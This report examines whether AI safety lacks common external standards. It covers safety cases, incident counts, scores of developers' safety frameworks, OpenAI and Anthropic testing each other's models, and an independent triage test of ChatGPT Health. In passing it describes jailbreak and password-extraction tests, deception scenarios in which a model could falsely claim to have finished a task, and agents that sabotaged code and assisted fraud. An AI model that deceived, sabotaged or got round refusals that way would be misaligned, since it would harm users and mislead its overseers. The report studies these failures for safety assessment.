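# Gaps in the safety case for deploying AI at scale without common external standards

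## Safety cases, external standards and the argument about present harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, often because a regulator must accept the case before work can start. Companies that build general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, by contrast, mostly choose their own safety tests, run them, and decide whether the results are good enough for release. As a result, people outside the company can rarely tell whether one system is safer than another.

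Much of the writing on AI safety concerns dangers that more capable systems may bring. A separate argument is that some of the hundreds of millions of people who already use these systems come to harm, and that common external standards would have prevented part of that harm. This is hard to prove, largely because the data that would settle it are held by the companies or do not exist.

### What a safety case contains

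A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to tell customers whether two non-prescription medicines are safe to take together. Its safety case opens with the claim that the chatbot is acceptably safe for that job. The claim is limited to a specific setting of use, in which adults ask roughly 5,000 questions a week about the 400 products on the chain's shelves.

The argument explains why the claim should hold. The dangerous event is a reply that approves a harmful pair of medicines. The chatbot looks up each pair in a table that pharmacists maintain, and it passes any question about pregnancy, children or prescription drugs to a human, so a dangerous reply should be rare. The evidence for these steps is the table's error record, logs of the hand-overs, and a trial in which pharmacists asked 10,000 questions and got no dangerous reply. If the pharmacy chain later licenses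 the chatbot to a search engine, where teenagers and pregnant women will use it, the safety case no longer applies, even though the software has not changed.

People writing safety cases tend to go straight from claim to evidence, skipping the argument that should connect them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*) point to a published template for AI systems in which the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence.

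The practice began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965. Its best-known form followed the 1988 explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every owner or operator of an offshore installation submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator. Regulations followed in 1992. According to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020), running an installation without an accepted case is an offence, and inspectors check afterwards that the company does what it promised in its case. Since April 2006, when revised regulations came into force, one case has covered the whole life of an installation, and the operator must get HSE's acceptance before making any significant change.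 Separate regulations set standards for particular hazards, such as fire, explosion and the design of wells. Operators can therefore choose how to argue their case, but they cannot set all of the targets it must meet.

Some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have borrowed the idea of a safety case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, the published documents in which a developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Feakins and colleagues think these developers have left out much of the original method. In their reading, AI researchers write the case at release and argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engineer argues from decisions made throughout design and manufacture and treats flight tests as only part of the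 evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms what a company had already decided.

### Standards, evaluations and audits

A common external standard is a single test and pass mark that an outside party sets for all developers. For example, a health regulator might require every medicines chatbot, including the pharmacy's, to answer the same 50,000 questions with no more than one dangerous reply.

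An external evaluation requires less, because any test run by people outside the company counts as one. A university team could put 1,000 questions to the chatbot and publish the errors without setting a pass mark. If the team put the same questions to three rival chatbots and scored them in the same way, it would have a comparable evaluation, which a customer could use to choose between the products.

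An audit is an outside check of a company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. The auditor would read the pharmacy's logs, interview its staff and find out whether questions about pregnancy went to a human. If the company wrote the criteria itself, an auditor may truthfully report that the company followed a poor rule, and nobody can use a clean audit to compare it with other companies.

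### The argument in numbered form

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, make one version of the argument about present harm. Both have tested models for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as outside members of its red-teaming network (red teamers attack a system to find its faults), and they hold that developers cannot close the gap between deployment and safety by testing themselves. Stripped to its steps, the general argument runs:

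1. Very many people use the system.
2. Outsiders do not know how often it fails dangerously, or cannot compare its failure rate with its rivals'.
3. Failures at that scale hurt people now.
4. A common outside test would have caught some of those failures before they did so.
5. Therefore the absence of such a test contributes to present harm.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical, and step 5 follows from them. The evidence for them is uneven.

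AI chatbots are already widely used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025. It also cites a December 2025 survey which found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share of a year earlier.

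The lack of comparable safety results is nearly as well documented. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of the field, lists which developers published results on shared tests for leading models from late 2025. Almost all reported scores on the same tests of mathematics, science and coding. On nine tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness, most entries were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. The developers did run their own safety tests, but seldom published the results in a form that allows comparison between models. Each company also decides for itself what risk is acceptable.

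The claim that AI is harming people now depends on evidence from individual cases, which varies a good deal in quality. An injury that follows a conversation with a chatbot may have had other causes.

The claim that a common test would have caught some failures is the weakest part of the argument, because it concerns something that did not happen. It is true only if the test covers the failure in question, the pass mark is strict enough to flag it, and somebody then fixes the system, restricts it or holds it back. AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark that outsiders have run on several leading models, offers indirect support. Stanford HAI reports that models which scored "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use all did worse when testers tried to trick them, so a common test can find faults. Finding them might not have spared anyone, though, and for some harms it probably would not have. Williams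 and Scurrell themselves point out that emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months, so a fixed test before release cannot detect it.

Saying that the missing standard "contributes" to harm means only that total harm would have been lower with a standard in place. It does not mean that the missing standard caused any particular injury or that a developer was negligent.

### Expected harm, and why an unknown rate proves nothing

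Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a product in mass use, the same idea gives a simple formula:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure

Exposure is how much people use the system, counted in users, conversations or miles. The failure rate is the share of uses that go dangerously wrong, and harm per failure is the average damage each failure causes.

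These figures are invented. Suppose the search engine that licensed the pharmacy's chatbot handles 200 million medicine questions a week, and that one dangerous reply in twenty leads to an injury. Suppose also that the only evidence about the failure rate is the original trial, which produced no dangerous replies to 10,000 questions. That result is consistent with very different failure rates.

| True failure rate (invented) | Chance that a trial of 10,000 questions finds nothing | Dangerous replies per week | Injuries per week |
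|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 200 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 2,000 | 100 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 60,000 | 3,000 |

The trial would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 questions, and that failure would still injure about 5,200 people a year. At the pharmacy, with 5,000 questions a week, it would produce a dangerous reply about once every five months. Testers would need about 300,000 questions in a row without a dangerous reply to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, and the questions would have to resemble what real users ask.

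The table shows neither that the product is safe at this scale, as a developer might argue from the clean trial, nor that it is dangerous, as a critic might argue from the 200 million weekly questions. On the trial evidence, the true number of injuries could be zero, and 3,000 a week is only just implausible. Harm per failure is also uncertain. Williams and Scurrell observe that the same error does far more damage when the person who believes it has the authority to act on it, for instance over money or medical treatment.

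Mengesha and colleagues applied the calculation to conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that harmful responses, in which the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful responses therefore fell from 60% to about a third while their number rose by two thirds, so a company that says its product is getting safer and a critic who says the harm is growing could both be right.

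These estimates are rough. The researchers applied OpenAI's published figures, for the share of its users who show signs of suicidal planning and for its models' results on deliberately difficult conversations, to every chatbot in the country because they had no equivalent figures from the other companies. The estimated levels are probably too high for ordinary conversations. The researchers' own simulation gave a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per use fell, and a 32% probability that the data support no classification.

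### What the incident counts can show

The most quoted numbers on present harm come from the AI Index, which takes them from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that editors assemble mainly from news reports. Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index report* (2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, which implies 149 for 2023. The 2026 edition gives 362 for 2025, up another 55%. Williams and Scurrell interpret this increase as a sign that deployment is growing faster than the capacity to assure safety.

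The counts do not support that reading, partly because there is no figure for exposure, meaning how much AI is used. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) lists four possible explanations for a doubling of reported harms: systems fail more often, reporting has improved, detection has improved, or people use twice as much AI. The totals do not show which is right. ChatGPT's user numbers do not measure the missing exposure, because the database also covers driverless cars, face recognition and faked videos. The rate of harm therefore cannot be shown to have fallen just because ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold over two years while incidents grew far more slowly.

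Incidents are also an uneven unit of measurement. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system, so a near miss and a death each count as one. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for harmful chatbot responses about self-harm in 2025, they found twelve entries, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate cases. Past totals also change as editors add old events. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gave 123 incidents for 2023, and comparing that initial figure with the 233 for 2024 would show a rise of 89%.

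In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that the increase in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and that news reports capture only a fraction of the harm people experience. Coverage leans towards dramatic events and events in English. The count also depends on the method used. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a second monitor that uses automated searches in many languages. It logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database holds for the whole of 2025.

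In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how badly press selection distorts the incident database. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision and the miles they drive, so something close to a true count exists for this one technology. The researchers compared that count with the driverless-car incidents in the database for each month from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would mean that the two series rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. The researchers also used each source to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the two sets of labels agreed barely more often than by chance. Over the four years with mileage data, the database's monthly count stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell, though not by a statistically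 significant amount.

Driverless cars are a small part of the database, and it may record other kinds of incident more accurately. But where the press-based record could be checked against a mandatory one, the two did not match. Many individual entries still describe real injuries and support the premise that AI systems hurt people now. The annual totals, however, are not evidence that AI is becoming more or less dangerous per use.

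### Objections and replies

When a system does more good than harm, delaying its release also harms people, because each week that a regulator holds it back they go without its help. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis must subtract the harm a system prevents. Suppose the invented medicines chatbot causes 100 injuries a week and prevents 150 by warning people off bad combinations. A four-week delay for testing then leads to 200 more injuries than immediate release would have. If the test leads to a repair that halves the failures, the chatbot causes 50 fewer injuries a week, which makes up for the delay four weeks after release. If the test finds nothing to repair, the 200 additional injuries are not offset.

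The objection is therefore serious against slow tests that rarely find anything, and more serious where developers replace a model every few months, because a repair then has less time to make up for the delay. It is much weaker against quick tests, or tests that outsiders run while the product is already on sale. It also depends on the figure of 150, and companies that cite such benefits seldom publish a rate for them either.

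A different objection holds that the law already deals with harm. An injured person can sue, and the prospect of damages gives developers a reason to be careful even without an agreed test. Courts and tribunals have held companies to account for what their chatbots told customers. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and the claimant has to know whom to sue and prove what caused the harm. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Piper Alpha is a useful precedent. Britain had had a general workplace safety act for fourteen years when the platform exploded, and the government responded by imposing a duty to show safety in advance. Liability and standards also support each other, since a court can more easily decide whether a developer took reasonable care when there is an accepted test to measure against.

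The strongest objection to common external standards comes from people who work on risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of general-purpose models, and notes that most existing AI standards date from when AI systems were built for one narrow task. A premature standard could write a bad test into law, reward developers for training to it, and falsely reassure the public. Feakins and colleagues object for a related reason to proposals that would turn safety cases into rigid rules. Some properties may be impossible to score the same way everywhere, because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool can be wrong for a medical one.

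Whether a common standard is practical yet depends on the failure being tested. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developers, so a pass mark would be guesswork. It is far more straightforward to test whether a chatbot sends a person with chest pain to hospital, or produces a sexual image of a real woman on request. Stanford HAI's researchers likewise regard refusals of harmful requests as easier to score uniformly than fairness. The immaturity of the science also undermines developers' own safety claims, because a developer has no sound basis for declaring a system safe if nobody knows how to test it well enough to set a standard.

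### Five questions for each case

The argument has to be judged separately for each product, but the same five questions apply to all of them. The questions can also be used to assess what a law or voluntary agreement would change.

1. **Who tested the system before release?** The answer may be the developer alone, outsiders whom the developer chose, or a body with a right of access.
2. **Against what standard?** A test without a pass mark yields information but no decision, and a pass mark that the developer set can move.
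3. **Can anyone compare it with its rivals?** That takes the same method and the same measure, and for harms in actual use it takes exposure figures from each company.
4. **Who was harmed, and how strong is the causal evidence?** An allegation in a lawsuit, a simulated failure in a laboratory and a documented injury are different things. Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate of bad outcomes cannot show that the AI caused them without a comparison group that did not use it.
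5. **What held the developer to account?** Possible answers include a regulator's order, a court judgment, a contract, bad publicity and nothing at all, and it matters whether the pressure came before the harm or after it.

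## Twelve developers' safety frameworks scored on the same criteria

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published safety frameworks as they had promised. Six others, including the French company Mistral, had made the same promise but had not published a framework by the end of 2025. A framework usually specifies which test results would alarm the developer, so comparing the twelve is one way to find out whether developers hold themselves to a roughly common standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for SaferAI, a research organisation.

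### How the study scored the frameworks

The 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal for adapting risk management in nuclear power, aviation and banking to AI. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable, reducing risks, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. A framework scores from 0% to 100% on each criterion: 0% if it omits the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it addresses it in part. Firm promises earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two more checked all 780 scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each score.

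The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
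| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The objection that the science is too young for common standards applies more to risk analysis than to governance. As the last column shows, an AI developer that copied the best promises from all twelve frameworks would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run an audit department or a board risk committee. The low risk analysis score may be because nobody has yet developed the methods. An outside body could therefore demand a good deal on governance now, but would have much less basis for setting numerical limits on risk.

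However, the 54% reflects only what the frameworks promise on paper. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The ranking also calls for some caution. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, and because the scores rest on judgement, a gap as small as the one between Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%) means little.

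### A high score and a low score

One criterion is how often a developer commits to repeating its tests for dangerous abilities. This matters because a model can become more capable after release, through further training or new tools. Anthropic scored 100% because it had committed to retesting at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used for its models had grown by a set amount. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising new tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less because they had not committed to a regular schedule.

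Another criterion is whether a developer sets a measurable limit on how often a model's safeguards may fail. For example, a developer could meet it by promising that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model will succeed. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. Under an easier criterion, the limit can be stated in words. OpenAI scored 75% on that one for setting separate targets for resisting tricks, detecting misuse and restricting access. Meta scored 10% because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

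A company can get even a top mark for having a rule, whether or not the rule is good. Naver did not have to show that a sixfold rise is a sensible trigger. The researchers concede that a developer could set its trigger too high to catch anything dangerous and still score well.

### Missing documentation and unsafe products

A low score shows that a company has not written a commitment down, though its engineers may do the work anyway. The researchers read only the frameworks, not the reports that developers publish with individual models, so a careful company with a short framework could score below a careless one with a long framework. A company can also fail to do what its framework promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the customary report. Outsiders would need an audit to tell whether a company's practices match its framework.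 The researchers also chose an ambitious benchmark, based on practices that aviation and nuclear power developed over decades, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The scores are even less informative about harm to today's users, because most frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. A developer could score 100% and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The study supports the claim that outsiders cannot compare developers' safety, but it provides no evidence that anyone has been harmed as a result.

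### Weaker promises and missing oversight

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clear justification. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to outside testing of its safeguards, but in the August version, xAI said only that it might show outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a promise to immediately notify law enforcement with a statement that it "may notify" them, and removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released a month before the August version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

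Google DeepMind's earlier framework set an alarm for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The next version kept the alarm but dropped the number, and it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Some of these changes may have been improvements, if the original promises were badly designed, but the companies gave outsiders no way to judge. Anthropic did explain its February 2026 decision to abandon its promise to pause development unilaterally. The study scored the previous version of Anthropic's framework, so the 34% score does not reflect that change.

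Other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who profit by taking it. Most of the twelve frameworks describe no such separation. Eight companies scored 0% for having a senior risk officer, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. Anthropic has an officer who approves decisions to train and release models, but its framework does not make clear whether this person makes the decisions or checks them. At OpenAI, an advisory group reviews the test results, but the leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. G42 promises a yearly external audit of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promises an external audit roughly every year, limited to whether the company followed its own procedures.

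All twelve companies scored 0% on one further point: none promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

### The same risk, measured differently

Developers publish test results, often under shared headings such as "cyber" or "biological", but readers cannot compare them, partly because the companies define an alarming result differently. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack on a power grid that killed 500 people and did $5 billion of damage would exceed xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it, and no company says how probable such harm must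 be to count as unacceptable.

Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it may not apply once a rival has released something equally dangerous. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without them. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall at every company this way, since each company's baseline depends on the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that careful companies would be at a disadvantage if their rivals ignored fixed thresholds. Both points are reasonable arguments for a threshold that applies to every developer at once.

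The test procedure can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any task in a hacking test each time it tries. A developer that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 10%. If it allows twenty independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, it will report about 88% for the same model. Scores also differ when one company picks harder tasks, tests an earlier version of the model, or switches off the filters its customers will encounter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outsiders could interpret reported results more accurately if they knew such details, for instance whether the developer had tested a specially trained variant. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers' use of standard model documentation,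 which should contain these details, as uneven.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic removed some of these differences by running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in August, covering Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and four OpenAI models. Both companies relaxed some of the models' external safeguards for the tests, so the results reflect the models more than the finished products.

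In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to talk the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got a perfect score of 1.000. OpenAI also tested "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions, by putting 60 such questions in about 20 disguises each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But when OpenAI's staff read the replies, they concluded that most of this gap came from the automatic grader, which had marked some polite redirections as failures, so a ranking of the companies based only on these scores would have largely reflected grading errors.

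The companies' models differed more on factual questions, which they had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them and so made few false statements. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also many more false ones. Whether that makes o3 more or less safe depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which a general test cannot measure. To test for deception, OpenAI ran 13 artificial scenarios 100 times each. In one, the model faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. Overall, the two companies' models showed almost no difference.

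According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either company's finding alone, because each designed its own tests.

OpenAI warned against treating the exercise as an exact comparison. It had developed many of the prompts by attacking its own models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. In a test where the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answers, OpenAI's models did better when they received their instructions through a special developer channel. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left those results out and compared its own models in a weaker configuration than some customers use. The scenarios were also deliberately extreme, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary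 use.

The exercise also came too late to affect any release, since the models were already on sale and OpenAI had launched GPT-5, the successor to its tested models, before the results appeared. Neither company could count on a repeat. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools that same month because OpenAI had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new models.

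### What outside evaluators may see

Independent laboratories and government institutes also test models before release, on terms that the developer largely sets. They can usually question the model and sometimes read its written reasoning, but they cannot examine its inner workings. Charnock and colleagues found that testers also get little technical information, and only days for work that might take weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

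These limits make it easier to miss a danger. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, because it refuses to use it, or because the tester prompted it badly. Its answers alone do not always show the reason. With deeper access, an evaluator could inspect the calculations inside the model or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability appears. With more time, the evaluator could repeat tests and correct faulty ones, which would also protect the developer from false alarms.

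Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access to their models. An evaluator who can retrain a model learns how to defeat its safeguards, and one who works for several companies may carry secrets between them. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these problems as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. They propose three levels of access, from only questioning the model to fully inspecting it, partly because the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

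### Scores from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest scoring of the companies themselves. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American grade-point scale, on which 4.0 is an A. The table compares the results with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for the seven companies in both editions.

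| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) |

Six of the seven scores rose, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the institute changed some of its indicators between editions and the experts choose their own weights. Compared with the winter 2025 edition, only Meta's grade rose, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

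The experts' findings on the frameworks closely match those of Stelling and colleagues. Several companies had published fuller documents, but some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

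The index covers more than the frameworks, including results on shared safety tests and companies' handling of serious incidents. It also gives credit for lobbying positions, whistleblower policies and answering the institute's own survey, so a grade reflects a company's overall conduct. It does not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

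Outside tests of the models themselves have made more progress. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by a team with members at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. These are case studies, so they don't give a general failure rate. In December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that a project had found large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

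*Toward a safer future* (2026), published the same week by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced an index of how reliably dozens of models refuse harmful requests. The index is closer to the common standard that developers lack. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. The score also counts how often a model answers harmless questions on the same subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

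Customers can now compare products from many developers on this type of failure. Open and closed models are harder to compare, because Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their makers' own services and open ones without any safety filters. A determined attacker would face the same conditions, but the results mix the model's behaviour with the protection around it. The first version of the index also leaves out bias, manipulation, privacy and sexual images made without consent. Industry partners helped choose its subjects, and two of the most prominent, Microsoft and NVIDIA, are among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored. The index sets no pass mark, so a model with a poor score can stay on sale.

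## ChatGPT Health: independent tests that disagree about emergencies

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health or wellness. The company admitted a small group of early users and opened a waitlist for everyone else. It said the product was designed to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

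OpenAI had tested the product before the launch. Over two years, more than 260 physicians had commented on its models' answers, including on how urgently a model should send people to a clinician. OpenAI had also scored the underlying model on HealthBench, a test that grades answers to health questions against physician-written checklists. But HealthBench is OpenAI's own test, and the announcement did not include the product's score or a minimum passing score.

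Two days after the launch, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group and medical school, began the first independent test. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the product under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. The finding made headlines. Researchers in Sydney then tested other AI models on the same emergencies and found under-triage rates between 17% and 50%, depending on how they asked for the answer.

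### How the Mount Sinai team tested triage

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 patient cases from 21 fields of medicine. Each case had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests, making 60 vignettes. The team presented each vignette in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether somebody else had commented on the symptoms. They sent each of the 960 resulting messages in a new conversation.

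ChatGPT Health had to respond to the message by choosing one of four letters, which stood for monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. It had to choose even if it would normally have asked the patient a question first.

Three physicians on the research team set the correct answers by independently rating each vignette using clinical guidelines. They agreed closely, with a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. They accepted only one level of urgency for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half. The main results come from the half with one accepted level.

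| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency but badly on the least and most urgent ones. It told most patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. In the 33 emergencies it missed, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

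ChatGPT Health's explanations often identified the danger. One patient was a 36-year-old man with asthma who had used his inhaler four times without relief. The explanation for his case described his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but concluded that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay treatment in such a case.

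### Four vignettes and two illnesses

The figure of 33 out of 64 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 64 responses came from only four vignettes. Two described the man with asthma, and two described a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. Each patient appeared once with test results and once without.

ChatGPT Health missed the asthma emergency in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic one, ketoacidosis, in 5 of 32. The 52% average describes neither illness and depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked. It would have been 8% (5 misses in 64) if they had replaced asthma with a condition that the system always recognised, and 88% if they had replaced ketoacidosis with a case as difficult as the asthma one.

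The team later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these responses to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, but that figure is no more representative than the original, because the team chose emergencies that are easy to recognise. The team ran these tests on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main ones, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

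Before publication, one of the journal's reviewers questioned whether four emergency vignettes could support the paper's main claim (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Peer Review File*, 2026). The same reviewer later said that the researchers had not really stress-tested the system 960 times, because most of the variations hardly affected its answers. The researchers accepted that the emergency sample was small, but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously hurt patients.

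Both sides have a point. ChatGPT Health got the asthma case without test results wrong in 15 of 16 attempts, and one clear case like this is enough to show that a dangerous failure exists. Estimating how common such failures are requires testing many different emergencies.

### Reassuring relatives and missing crisis messages

In half of the messages, the patient passed on another person's opinion, for example that a friend had said it was nothing serious. In the borderline vignettes, the advice changed in 13% of responses with such a remark, compared with 3% without one. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, although Ramaswamy and colleagues stress this majority in their abstract. Of the 32 changes with a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. In the clear-cut cases, the remarks had no significant effect. Other people's opinions can therefore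 change the system's advice, but this study provides little evidence that they made the advice dangerous.

The study found no significant difference by race or sex, though it was too small to rule one out. The results are compatible with an under-triage risk for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher.

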